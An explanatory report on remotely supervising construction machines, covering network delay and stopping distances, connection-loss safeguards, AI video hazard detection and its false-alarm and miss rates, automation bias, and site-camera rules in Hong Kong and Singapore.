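A bulldozer moving at 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres a second, travels about 8 metres before it stops if the delays add up to 2.2 seconds and it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The breakdown below is illustrative, and a contractor should replace its times with measurements from its own site.

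| Stage | Seconds | Metres travelled | Can a better network shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
| Encoding (compressing the picture) | 0.10 | 0.3 | Partly |
| Transmission to the office | 0.10 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Display | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
| Noticing | 0.60 | 1.7 | No |
| Deciding and pressing stop | 0.80 | 2.2 | No |
| Command transmission | 0.10 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Machine response | 0.40 | 1.1 | No |
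| Braking | – | 1.9 | No |

This assumes that the supervisor is looking at the right screen. If she spends 10 seconds looking at another one first, the bulldozer travels another 28 metres, or 36 in total. A 10% downhill gradient also doubles the braking distance to almost 4 metres, because gravity reduces the deceleration by about 1 metre per second squared.

When an excavator swings in place at 10 revolutions a minute, its upper body turns 60 degrees a second. It therefore turns 132 degrees, more than a third of a circle, during the same 2.2-second delay before the swing brake starts to act. A worker standing a quarter-turn away would be hit before the stop command took effect.

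### What a faster network can and cannot do

In this example, the two transmission stages take 0.2 seconds, so a connection with no delay would save less than 0.6 of the 8 metres. Slowing the bulldozer from 10 to about 9.4 km/h would save as much. Extra bandwidth can also cut encoding time, because the picture needs less compression, but most of the distance comes from the supervisor's reactions and the machine's own response and braking.

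*TeleHairing* (2026) reports a test of a remotely driven haircutting robot. Moving to remote operation mainly increased the delay between the operator's controls and the cloud server, while timings on the robot's side stayed similar.

Distance itself adds little delay on Earth. A brain-imaging paper, *Brain functional connectivity under teleoperation latency*, cites a round-trip delay of about 560 milliseconds between London and Toronto. Light in a straight optical fibre would make that trip in about 60 milliseconds, so most of the delay must come from equipment and processing along the way. Over a straight fibre, the 550 kilometres in Obayashi's demonstration would add only about 6 milliseconds to a round trip. For the Moon, however, the same paper puts signal travel alone at around 2,560 milliseconds, which no equipment can reduce.

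Good equipment can keep the delay short. Jud and colleagues report a delay of 100 milliseconds for the five camera streams from their walking excavator. The delay may be longer on an ordinary site. 出石 and 浜本 write that public lines, which Kajima used near Sendai instead of a private network, are limited in speed and capacity.

Caterpillar's *Data Driven Developments* describes another arrangement, in which trailers around the site relay data to and from a central hub. Such a network takes work to set up. In Stoller's *Operating at a distance*, a manager at the equipment supplier SMS Equipment says that a contractor whose machines move every few days is unlikely to use supervised autonomy at present because the network is too much trouble.

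### Move and wait

Someone supervising an autonomous machine notices the delay mainly when she intervenes, while a teleoperator notices it with every movement of the levers. The teleoperator sees that the bucket has not reached the rock and keeps pushing, although the real bucket is already past it. She then pulls back and overshoots the other way. According to the brain-imaging paper, delays above 50 milliseconds can significantly increase this overshooting.

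Operators often respond to delay by making one short movement, releasing the lever and waiting for the picture to show the result before making the next. This prevents most overshooting, because the operator never steers by an outdated picture, but each movement takes at least one signal round trip.

Seo, Gupta and Ham (2024) studied delayed control of an excavator on a simulated Moon in *Exploratory study on time-delayed excavator teleoperation in virtual lunar construction simulation*. Their 36 participants, recruited through a university and mostly studying construction-related subjects, wore headsets and used two joysticks. Each had ten minutes to pick up two rocks, one at a time, and drop them into a truck. They did this first without delay, then with a constant delay of 3 seconds and with a delay that changed every second between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. Half had the constant delay first,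 and the rest had the varying delay first.

Without delay, all 36 participants moved both rocks, in 225 seconds on average. Only 12 did so with the constant delay, and only 9 with the varying delay. The paper also gives success rates of 54% and 47%, which seem to contradict these counts but probably refer to rocks rather than people. With the constant delay, 12 participants moved both rocks and 9 moved none, so the other 15 moved one. That makes 39 rocks out of 72, or 54%.

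The 12 who succeeded with the constant delay needed 476 seconds on average, compared with 186 seconds without it. Longer pauses between joystick inputs accounted for some of the extra time. While participants were picking up a rock, these pauses averaged 4.0 seconds instead of 1.4, but the number of inputs did not change significantly. Nobody had taught them to wait between inputs, and a few at first thought the joystick was broken.

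Participants who performed well without the delay also tended to perform better with it. Those who later moved neither rock with the delay had averaged 5.1 collisions without it, while those who later moved both had averaged 1.6. The groups are small, but a contractor could reasonably test operators on a simulator without delay before giving them a slow connection.

Moving and waiting has a safety benefit that the experiment did not test. Each movement is short and ends by itself, so the machine is often at rest when something goes wrong. The drawback is that it can narrow the operator's gaze. In the eye-tracking examples from Seo and colleagues, the operator's gaze swept smoothly ahead of the bucket when there was no delay, but stayed within a narrow area for three to five seconds when there was. An operator staring at the bucket to see whether it has moved is less likely to notice someone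 approaching from the side.

The simulated excavator stayed in one place, the scene contained no people to avoid, and the three-second delay was far longer than that of a good site connection. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people adapt than of how much output a contractor would lose. The display also responded immediately to head movements, which a real camera on the Moon could not do.

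### Delays of a second or less

The delay at which remote control stops working probably depends on the task. *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024) reports tests of a robot for collecting planetary samples. Performance held up with a round-trip delay of one second, but at two seconds, the success rate for fitting a sample into a slot fell from 90% to 65%. Surgery tolerates less delay, and Seo and colleagues cite a study in which delays above 400 milliseconds affected surgeons' performance.

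If engineers cannot shorten the delay, they can try to make it less disruptive. Du, Vann and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory manipulation as a countermeasure to robot teleoperation delays*, had 41 students use a simulated robot arm to move four cubes past obstacles. A motorised hand controller let them feel weight and contact. The researchers delayed the picture by 250 to 1,000 milliseconds and varied the timing of the touch feedback. In one condition, a physics program generated the feedback immediately. In another, the feedback arrived with the delayed picture, and in a third it arrived after 250 milliseconds regardless of the picture's delay. A control condition had no delay.

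Immediate touch made people significantly faster than either kind of delayed touch, though still slower than with no delay. It is unclear whether it also made them more accurate, because the detailed results show a significant improvement in where they placed the cubes, but the paper's summary table shows no difference. Every condition included touch, so the experiment can't show whether immediate simulated touch is better than no touch, which is what most remote excavator operators have now.

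The method has two weaknesses for construction. The physics program can only simulate contact with objects in its model, so an operator would feel the expected soil but not an unexpected water pipe. The method can also make the picture's delay seem shorter than it is. When touch feedback was immediate, 18 per cent of participants underestimated the delay, and one judged a 750-millisecond delay to be 100 milliseconds. This may make digging more pleasant, but an operator who has to stop a machine needs to know how old the picture is.

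### Why a varying delay can be harder

An operator can learn to anticipate a constant delay. If the bucket always responds half a second late, she can release the lever half a second early. When the delay changes, the same timing makes the bucket stop in the wrong place.

Varying delay can also make a movement last longer than the operator intended. Suppose an operator swings an excavator at 60 degrees a second and holds the lever for one second. If the start command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the stop command takes 0.7, the machine swings for 1.5 seconds and turns 90 degrees instead of 60, even though the operator made no mistake and could not have predicted the overshoot.

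Yet Seo and colleagues found no significant difference between constant and varying delay in time, workload or the operators' sense of control. This is probably because operators moved the bucket and then waited until it had visibly stopped, so they didn't need to know whether the delay was 2.5 seconds or 3.5. The result may not apply to a site connection where the delay is normally 0.2 seconds and occasionally 2. Operators there would usually have no reason to wait, so they would be working continuously when a long delay occurred.

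Engineers can even out variation in the delay by time-stamping each command and having the machine carry it out after a fixed delay. This makes the average delay longer, so it isn't worthwhile for an operator who already makes a move and then waits to see the result. Stop commands should skip this added delay. In the two-armed drilling robot built by Chen and colleagues, an emergency stop overrides both the operator's and the software's commands and halts all motion.

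In simulated trials reported in *TEAR* (2026), longer delay mainly slowed a robot's task. Moderate data loss had little effect, but severe loss made the task fail more often and could leave the robot acting on outdated commands.

### How a machine detects a lost connection

If the connection fails, a stop command from the office can't reach the machine. The usual protection is a heartbeat signal, a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals to show that the connection is working. A timer on the machine, called a watchdog, restarts with each message and stops the machine if it runs out. A broken cable, a failed radio or a crashed office computer will therefore stop the machine, because each interrupts the messages.

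*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that went out of range just before it would have received the command to stop. Its motor controller kept carrying out the previous command. The researchers put a watchdog timer on the controller board itself to shut the motors down after one second without a signal. A timer running on the robot's computer couldn't stop the motors if that computer crashed.

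A heartbeat can also reveal faults in the software. In the surgical robot examined in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), the control software stops sending the heartbeat signal when it detects a command for excessive motor current. A separate safety processor then puts the robot into emergency stop.

How long a machine may go without a signal before it stops varies widely between industries. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives typical limits below 30 milliseconds for factory machines. The rescue robot in *Athena* (2026) cuts its power after 300 milliseconds. At 10 km/h, a bulldozer would travel 8 centimetres in 30 milliseconds, 0.8 metres in 300 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in the one second allowed for the public-space robots. It would then travel further while responding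 and braking.

If a machine is set to stop after too short a delay, brief radio faults will interrupt the work. At the finals of a telepresence competition, the robot in *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023) paused its arms whenever commands arrived more than 100 milliseconds late. The team dealt with this by sending each arm command redundantly and restarting the arms automatically. Redundant transmission would suit a construction site, but automatic restart is riskier there because somebody may have walked up to the stopped machine during the outage.

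Caterpillar says that a machine may lose contact for seconds or minutes behind a hill or building, then send its data once the link returns. That delay is acceptable for production records, but nobody in the office can stop the machine while contact is lost. Letting it keep working without a connection is defensible only if it can detect people and stop by itself.

A heartbeat signal can keep working when nobody is watching the machine. The public-space robots also had a partial safeguard against this. Their motors ran only while the operator held down a button, and releasing it stopped them at once. Holding a button is far more practical for someone driving one machine than for someone supervising six.

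### Frozen pictures

Video and commands often travel as separate streams, so the heartbeat signal can keep arriving after the picture has frozen. The office computer can detect this if the camera attaches a time and a running number to every frame. It compares the time with its own synchronised clock and checks that the numbers keep increasing. If a frame is too old, the software should grey out the picture instead of leaving the last good one on the screen.

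The camera has to timestamp each image when it captures it. If a later device adds the time, a stuck camera could keep sending the same image and each copy would get a new timestamp. Software can detect this by comparing successive frames, since sensor noise makes them slightly different even when the camera is filming an empty road. Heavy compression may remove that noise, so the check works best on the camera itself.

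A warning on the screen still relies on the supervisor to react. If a machine needs remote supervision to work safely, a frozen picture should make it slow down or stop, just as a missing heartbeat signal does.

### When stopping is dangerous

A safe stop brings a machine, without human help, to a state that creates no further danger. Halting alone may not achieve this. If a crane carrying a concrete pipe on 10 metres of cable at 1 metre a second stops dead, the pipe swings about a metre each way, taking around six seconds for each full swing. It could crush anyone guiding it by hand. A gradual stop would reduce the swing, but the crane would travel further.

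Once the load hangs still, the crane has to hold it. Lowering it to the ground is safer if the ground is clear, but a crane that has lost its connection may be unable to detect whether it is. The lift planner should therefore decide how the crane will respond to a lost connection at each stage of the lift, and keep people out from under the load throughout.

"Stop" also means different things in different control systems. When the link fails, the dental robot in *Haptic bilateral teleoperation system for free-hand dental procedures* (2025) holds the last valid position it received, so it stays still. A machine that holds its last valid speed instead keeps moving, which caused the problem with the public-space robot.

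Cutting the power also does not always make a machine safe. The wheeled base in *NimbRo Avatar* (2021) loses power at an emergency stop so that people can push it out of the way by hand. That is sensible on a flat indoor floor, but a dump truck with freely turning wheels could roll away on a slope, so heavy machines need brakes that engage when power is lost.

A machine may be in an unsafe place to stop. A truck that halts just past a bend blocks the truck behind it, and an excavator that halts on a beach may be caught by the rising tide. To stop safely, these machines may first need to drive a short, pre-planned route to a waiting area, using only their own sensors.

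### What an office can stop in time

Suppose the surveyor starts walking towards the bulldozer at 1.4 metres a second from 15 metres away, while it approaches him at 10 km/h. With the delays assumed earlier, the machine takes 3.6 seconds to stop. In that time it covers 8 metres and he covers 5, which leaves about 2 metres between them. If the supervisor notices him half a second later than assumed, there is no distance left between the surveyor and the machine.

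A remote supervisor therefore can't be the main protection against hazards within a few metres of a moving machine, such as a worker stepping out from behind a truck, an excavator swinging towards someone beside it, or a load slipping from its sling. That protection has to come from detection on the machine, stop buttons on site and physical separation.

A supervisor in the office has a real chance of stopping a machine in time when a hazard takes longer to develop. Bringing the bulldozer to rest takes nearly 14 seconds if she spends the first 10 looking at another screen, and longer if the scene is unfamiliar and she has to work out what is happening. She can reasonably expect to stop it for a pedestrian who is still a minute's walk from the exclusion zone, or for a truck that has taken the wrong haul road. She can also halt every machine below a slope when a crack opens at the top, if the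 slope holds long enough and the connection is working.

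## How AI detection and summaries change what the supervisor sees

A supervisor who watches the wrong screen for ten seconds can miss the chance to stop a machine. Video analysis software can direct her to the right screen and cover far more cameras than she can watch. But she sees less of the site directly, because the software selects which moments she is shown, and nobody may ever review the rest of the footage.

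### From video to a written summary

A camera looking down on a trench might show a worker in a helmet standing at the edge, near an excavator with its engine off. A second worker is in the trench, with only the top of his head showing. A crack has opened in the soil along the edge, so the side may be about to collapse.

Most systems begin with object detection. The software draws boxes around the kinds of object its developers trained it to recognise, and gives each box a label and a score for how well the label fits. Here it outlines the standing worker, his helmet and the excavator. It has no label for cracks, so it does not record the crack. It also leaves out the head in the trench, which scores too low.

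A second program compares the boxes with safety rules, such as "no person within five metres of an excavator". It reports a violation because nothing in the boxes shows that the engine is off. *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (Adil, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example of the same weakness, in which a detector can find a tool but may not distinguish one in a cabinet from one lying dangerously on the ground. The second program also leaves out anything that breaks no written rule.

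The software then ranks the violations by severity and score, and may merge repeated ones. Merging shortens the list but can hide a pattern. For example, a single merged alert doesn't show that five people walked past the excavator within an hour, which may mean that the proper footpath has flooded.

At the end of the shift, a language model might write, "One proximity alert, closed. Helmet compliance 100%." Both statements are accurate, and a manager reading them would probably conclude that the trench was fine. The crack was the most dangerous thing in the scene, but the first step left it out, and each later step used only the previous step's output.

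Other systems build a new picture of the site instead of selecting parts of it to show. Caterpillar combines data from laser scanners, radar, GPS and cameras into a constantly updated 360-degree digital view, according to Waldschmidt (2026), in *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES*. The company's technology chief said in a trade-fair presentation that its machines' fast decisions support "informed oversight", but the presentation included no test results. Combining sensor data can also lose information. If the radar picks up something in a dust cloud and the camera doesn't, the software has to draw either a person or empty ground. The supervisor will not know that the readings conflicted unless the display marks it.

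### A missed hazard looks like a safe site

The central weakness of supervising through alerts is that when a detector misses a hazard, the screen looks the same as when nothing is wrong. The supervisor can correct a false alarm by watching the clip, but a missed hazard produces no alert for her to check.

An empty alert list may mean that the site is safe. It may also mean that someone is hidden behind a spoil heap, that the hazard is of a type the system is not set up to detect, that mud covers the lens, or that the program has crashed. Software can check for the last two. But a "system running" light shows only that the program is working, and a working program still cannot detect a person in a trench who is out of the camera's view.

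Missed hazards distort a contractor's view of how accurate the detector is, because they are harder to count than false alerts. Staff who open every alert soon know how many are false, but they have to review footage the detector did not flag to learn how many hazards it missed.

### Why most alerts can be false

In an invented example, a system analyses 10,000 ten-second clips, about what three cameras record in a nine-hour shift, and 20 of the clips contain a real hazard. The detector finds 90% of the hazards and wrongly flags 2% of the other clips, which a buyer would probably consider good performance.

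The detector raises 18 true alerts and misses two hazards. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,980 safe clips, which adds about 200 false alarms. About one in twelve of the 218 alerts is real, and a new alert arrives every two and a half minutes.

The cause is the rarity of hazards more than the quality of the detector. If 2,000 of the 10,000 clips showed a violation, perhaps because hardly anyone was wearing a helmet, the same detector would raise 1,800 true alerts and 160 false ones, so more than nine in ten alerts would be real. A successful trial on missing helmets is therefore poor evidence of how the system will perform on rare events such as a person standing under a suspended load.

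Engineers can change the balance by moving the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. The table uses the same 10,000 clips, again with invented detection rates:

| Threshold | Hazards found | Hazards missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 6 | 20 | 2 in 5 |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 200 | 1 in 12 |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 500 | 1 in 27 |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one catches one more hazard but adds 300 false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a person under a crane load but clearly isn't for a missing vest, so a contractor should set a separate threshold for each type of hazard.

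The table also assumes that the supervisor checks every alert equally carefully, which is unlikely. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly to alarms, or to ignore them, after many have proved false. Even a diligent supervisor can develop it, because when eleven alerts in twelve are false, dismissing them all unseen is right most of the time. If she dismisses one real alert in ten at the low threshold, she acts on about 17 hazards, fewer than the 18 she would have seen at the middle threshold.

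For construction, this argument rests more on arithmetic and common sense than on measurement. Cui, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeBuild-Bench* that false alarms can make automated inspection hard to trust in routine use, but they tested software and did not observe supervisors.

### Models that describe hazards in words

Vision-language models, which describe images in words, could in principle detect the crack in the trench because they don't depend on a fixed list of labels and can recognize how objects in an image relate to each other. Test results so far are not encouraging about their reliability on construction sites.

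Adil and colleagues built a system that turns safety guidelines into instructions for a vision-language model, then tested several models on 1,100 site images. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with a BERTScore of 0.906, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.888. BERTScore measures how closely one text resembles another in wording and meaning, so these scores are not accuracy rates. A high score doesn't show how many hazards a model missed, because sentences as similar as "the scaffold has a guardrail" and "the scaffold has no guardrail" can differ on whether there is a hazard. Adil and colleagues also found that the models' slowness would complicate real-time use.

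*SafeBuild-Bench* gives error rates. Cui and colleagues selected about 3,000 images from more than 100,000 inspection records, each a photograph with a note, from over 50 construction locations between July and November 2025. They had safety experts label the images, then tested 15 models on them without giving the models any special training.

In one task, the models chose the main hazard in a photograph from four options that people often confuse. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was right 55.8% of the time, GPT-4o was right 34.3% of the time, and the weakest did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. In the other task, the models had to describe the hazard in their own words or state that there was none. Qwen3-VL-Plus was best at recognising whether a hazard was present, answering correctly for 79.9% of photographs.

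The models made different kinds of errors. Kimi-K2.5, which had the highest overall score, made serious errors on 304 of 1,114 descriptions. In about half of these, it described a plausible hazard that did not match the experts' finding, and in nearly a third, it reported a hazard in a safe scene. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B made serious errors on 495, and about 70% of those were real hazards that it missed, often generically stating that the scene was safe. Kimi's errors would waste the supervisor's time, although a wrong description of a dangerous place might still make her look at it. Qwen's missed hazards would falsely reassure her, so she would have no reason to look.

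Nearly all the serious errors came from failing to recognise the hazard rather than from describing it badly, so fluent, specific wording is not evidence that a description is correct.

Some of the apparent mistakes are probably faults in the benchmark. When Cui and colleagues rechecked 60 of the hardest multiple-choice cases, they kept the original answer for only 78% of them. A language model also graded the written descriptions, though it agreed with human graders on whether a hazard was present about as often as the human graders agreed with each other. Developers have since released stronger general models, which may do better.

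### Photographs and working sites

Neither test shows how often a model would be wrong on live video, where the error rate could be higher or lower. Cui and colleagues chose images that had confused a small model, so their set is harder than ordinary footage. But they also preferred clear images, and inspectors had taken the photographs during safety checks. An inspector who sees a missing guardrail walks up to photograph it, whereas a fixed camera may record the same gap as a few pixels behind a parked truck.

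Scores also varied with the season, typically by 8 to 13 percentage points between a model's best and worst months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, ranged from 46.4% in July to 54.6% in October, although October had only 66 questions. A contractor who accepts a system after a good summer month should test it again when the evenings get dark.

The closest thing to a test on working sites is Singapore's trial of SafeSite VA, software that analyses video from site cameras. The Straits Times' *AI-enabled CCTV trial ongoing at 14 construction sites in Singapore* (2026) describes a six-hectare site at Pasir Ris where 10 of the 31 cameras have the software. The software flags workers without protective equipment, under suspended loads, close to machinery, at height without railings or in off-limits areas. The supervisor gets a phone message with a four-second clip, according to AsiaOne's *New AI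 system helps detect unsafe behaviour at construction sites* (2026).

The contractor's safety manager told reporters that staff now usually respond within 15 seconds. A surveyor on foot covers about 20 metres in that time, and the manager said the system is unlikely to prevent an accident already under way. He also mentioned problems with connectivity, camera upkeep and tuning. The two reports give no miss rate or false-alarm rate, so the trial shows that alerts arrive quickly but provides little evidence of how often the system fails to send one.

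### When instructions narrow the view

A vision-language model can also omit a hazard it can recognise because it was asked about something else. Shin (2026) tested this, mainly in radiology, in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. He wrote 64 case descriptions, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest.

When asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two OpenAI models mentioned the second finding in fewer than one case in ten, and two Anthropic models did so in about half. When told to report only the nodule, none mentioned the second finding. The effect was weaker in a set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were easier to see.

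The models may have left out the second hazard because they were following the strictest instruction, but a request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid mentioning anything else. In either case, the supervisor wouldn't hear about the hazard. The work is a single-author preprint about medicine and driving, so its percentages don't carry over to construction. But site systems could have the same problem, because the usual way to make a model useful to a safety manager is to give it a list of rules to check. A model told to look for helmets and harnesses may leave out the crack, even if it would describe it when asked an open question.

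### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a system's output, or its lack of an alert, without adequately checking other evidence. On a site, it can lead a supervisor to interrupt work by stopping a machine over a false alert. It can also lead to a potentially fatal mistake if the supervisor assumes an area is safe because the camera system has raised no alert.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users in aviation and monitoring tasks have made both kinds of error with older automation. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI system's suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. So in a control room where dismissing an alert takes one click and opening the full recording takes six, the supervisor will open few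 recordings.

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than such experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and where experts did show the bias on such tasks, the evidence was much weaker. But Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received wrong advice about chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those who received correct advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

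No construction experiment appears to have tested whether seeing an AI's verdict changes a person's judgment of a hazard. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) comes close. Its participants viewed photographs of 60 construction scenes, each in a hazardous and a corrected version. They saw each photograph for up to three seconds and judged it safe or hazardous while researchers recorded their brain activity, but they were not shown an AI's verdict.

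People can also trust software too little. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that some people prefer a human's judgement even when an algorithm is more accurate, and that the causes and remedies of automation bias remain uncertain. A site supervisor could plausibly trust software too little and too much at the same time. If she gets two hundred false alarms a shift, she could learn to distrust alerts but still assume all is well when there are none, because she never sees what the system misses.

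### Hong Kong and Singapore

In February 2023, Hong Kong made its Smart Site Safety System (4S) compulsory on public works contracts above HK$30 million, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Smart Site Safety System*. 4S combines a communication network, a central platform, and devices that monitor activities and identify hazards. The government also subsidises it on private projects, and the Construction Industry Council awards a label to sites that have adopted it satisfactorily.

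By August 2026, about 80% of the city's sites had 4S. According to RTHK's *Hong Kong to enforce smart safety systems on sites* (2026), the development secretary, Bernadette Linn, said that accident rates fell roughly 20% between 2023 and 2025, and largely credited the system. At the same event, the council's chairman, Thomas Ho, said that the industry had already recorded 15 fatal accidents that year, as many as in all of 2025.

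The death rate has not fallen with the accident rate. Lam (2026), in *A veteran labour rights activist discusses Hong Kong's high construction industry fatality*, gives Labour Department figures of 9.3 construction deaths per 100,000 workers in 2016, 17.8 in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is too small to mean much, since it rests on 21 deaths, but nothing in the series suggests that 4S has made sites less deadly. The counts also vary by source. Ho's total for 2025 was 15 fatal accidents. The Standard's *Safety manager dies after falling 10 floors at Kowloon City construction site* (2026) reported that a victims' association had counted 17 deaths in 2026 by 3 August, three weeks before Ho put the number of fatal accidents at 15.

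Both trends could be real if 4S prevents minor injuries but does little about falls from height. Underreporting of minor injuries may also explain part of the gap. Fay Siu, who directs the victims' association, told Lam that nobody can cover up a death, but that imported workers with minor injuries sometimes have to accept an employer's settlement. Death counts are therefore more trustworthy than injury counts, although there are few deaths.

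Results from individual owners don't settle the question either. The Hong Kong Housing Society's accident rate fell from 8.68 per thousand workers in its *Sustainability Report 2023/24* to 2.63 in its *Sustainability Report 2024/25*, but the society had put 4S on all new projects since March 2023, so both years came after the change. It offers no comparison with similar sites that lacked the system. Without one, neither its figures nor Linn's can separate the effect of 4S from changes in the work, the workforce or enforcement.

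Singapore's rule requires less. Since June 2024, every construction site with a contract worth S$5 million or more has had to have cameras wherever dangerous work takes place, such as work at height, excavation, lifting and work near vehicles, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Video surveillance system (VSS) for construction sector*. Contractors must keep recordings for at least 30 days, or 180 days after a reportable incident. *FAQs for video surveillance system (VSS) for construction worksites* (2024) lists live streaming and video analytics as optional. The ministry recommends reviewing footage periodically, but a site can comply even if nobody watches it until after an accident.

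Singapore's workplace death rate fell from 1.2 per 100,000 workers in 2024 to 0.96 in 2025. SafeSite can account for almost none of the drop, because the rate covers all industries and the system was on trial at only 14 sites, and only in the second half of 2025. A minister said that unsafe practices at Pasir Ris had declined, but he did not elaborate. *Workplace safety* (Ng, 2026) reports that the construction industry held a safety time-out in July 2026 after a series of deaths.

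### What continuous coverage offers, and what it costs workers

The cameras can still be useful despite the weak accident figures. Ten cameras running for ten hours produce a hundred hours of video a day, and software analyses the last hour the same way as the first. A supervisor on foot may pass a given scaffold twice a day, so a detector that finds only 70% of the people without harnesses there will still find many she would have missed.

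Walking inspections are also dangerous. A 39-year-old safety manager died on 3 August after falling about ten floors while inspecting a building in Kowloon City, which brought the victims' association's count to 17. Recordings also help after an accident, because investigators can see what happened instead of relying on frightened or absent witnesses.

This coverage reduces workers' privacy. AsiaOne reports that SafeSite's dashboard lets government agencies as well as contractors follow several sites at once, so people a bricklayer will never meet can watch him work. Under Singapore's guidance, contractors should keep cameras out of private areas such as restrooms, limit access to recordings and set rules for how long to keep them. These rules sensibly limit misuse, but they don't give workers any say in whether their employers film them.

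Cameras also change behaviour, which is partly their purpose. The minister who visited Pasir Ris called them a "permanent safety officer" and said their presence encourages the right behaviour. But workers may behave differently only where they know a camera is analysing them. If a worker clips on his harness in view of the cameras and unclips it elsewhere, alerts will fall but he will still be at risk out of view. A drop in recorded violations is therefore weak evidence of a safer site unless somebody also checks the places the software doesn't cover.

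The causes of an accident may not be visible as violations. Ho said that all 15 fatal accidents in 2026 involved a culture of rushing, in which everyone from the top down to the foreman says "hurry up". Siu told Lam that Hong Kong crews often complete a floor in four or five days, while crews in other countries may take 10 to 20, and that layers of subcontracting shorten the time further. No detector has a category for a schedule that is too short. Hong Kong added three categories of 4S device in July 2026 to cover more high-risk work, which will help with those particular hazards. According to CNA's *Technology can make worksites safer, but good practices remain key*, the same minister said in July that accidents in Singapore increasingly happen during routine work, which may be harder to put into categories.

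### Finding what the software missed

The simplest remedy is to keep the original video one click away. A four-second clip shows a man without a helmet but may not show why he took it off or who is standing behind him. The supervisor should be able to open the live video, rewind a minute and switch to a neighbouring camera. This helps her judge an alert but does little about events the AI misses, because she has no particular reason to open a camera that hasn't raised an alert.

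Showing the software's confidence has a similar limit. A score beside each alert can help the supervisor decide which to open first, provided that about 80% of alerts marked 80% are real. Cui and colleagues caution that blur, rain or an obstructed view can also make a model less certain, so a low score may reflect poor visibility more than a low chance of danger. The software also shows no score for a hazard it failed to detect.

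A map of blind areas deals more directly with the absence of alerts. It would shade every part of the site that no working camera covers, and mark separately the parts that a camera films but no software analyses. At Pasir Ris, the second group would include any area that only the other 21 cameras cover. The map needs updating as scaffolds rise and spoil heaps grow, and it should list the hazards that the software checks for in each area. The supervisor would then see "no missing helmets detected here", which is harder to mistake for "safe" than "no alerts" is.

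Supervisors can measure misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged footage, but this takes many hours. In the earlier example, the 9,782 unflagged clips contain two hazards. A reviewer who watches 100 of them has about a 2% chance of finding at least one hazard. For an even chance, she would have to watch about 2,900 clips, or eight hours of video. Random review can therefore audit the system over months, but it is nearly useless for catching a miss on the day it happens. Contractors can make review more productive by sampling footage from dusk, rain and cameras that have gone unusually long without an alert. They can also place a dummy under a crane hook 50 times and count the alerts, which measures the miss rate directly, though only for hazards they think to stage.

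A cheaper option is to ask a second, separate model an open question: did the first model leave out anything important? When Shin tested this in 24 scenarios, the second model restored every omitted finding. On a site, it would probably also raise more false alarms, because Cui and colleagues found that models often report hazards in safe scenes. Asking the question once an hour for each camera would limit these false alarms.

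Workers can report problems that cameras don't record, such as a crack in a trench, a harness point that feels loose or a foreman who wants the floor finished by Friday. They will do so only if it is safe for them. Siu told Lam about imported workers who stopped pursuing injury claims because they feared that employers would blacklist them. Cameras can make workers more afraid to report. The safety manager at Pasir Ris said that faster responses let the contractor take action against the person committing the unsafe act, and a worker who expects punishment from the office is unlikely to call the office about a hazard. A contractor who wants workers to report hazards should let them do so anonymously and tell the crew what it did about each report.

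## How attention and understanding decline during monitoring

When software misses a crack in a trench, the supervisor may still see it on the video. Her chances depend on how long she has been watching, how closely she has followed the machines' work, and how recently she has done that work herself. These decline at different speeds:

| What declines | Level of situation awareness most affected | How quickly |
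|---|---|---|
| Detection of rare signals | Perception | Within about half an hour |
| Knowledge of what the automation is doing and why | Comprehension and projection | Soon after she stops following the work; rebuilding it may take 15 to 30 minutes |
| Skill in diagnosing faults and taking over | Comprehension and projection, then the response itself | Gradually, without practice |

Endsley treats all three as parts of the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of detecting a fault and resuming control after automation has been doing the work. The research comes mostly from laboratories, process plants, aircraft and cars, so it applies to construction only by analogy.

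### Why people miss rare events

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

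Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank circle, one step every second, and report the occasional skipped step. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* says about 12 per half-hour. That means the pointer skipped roughly once every 100 to 150 steps. Some volunteers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

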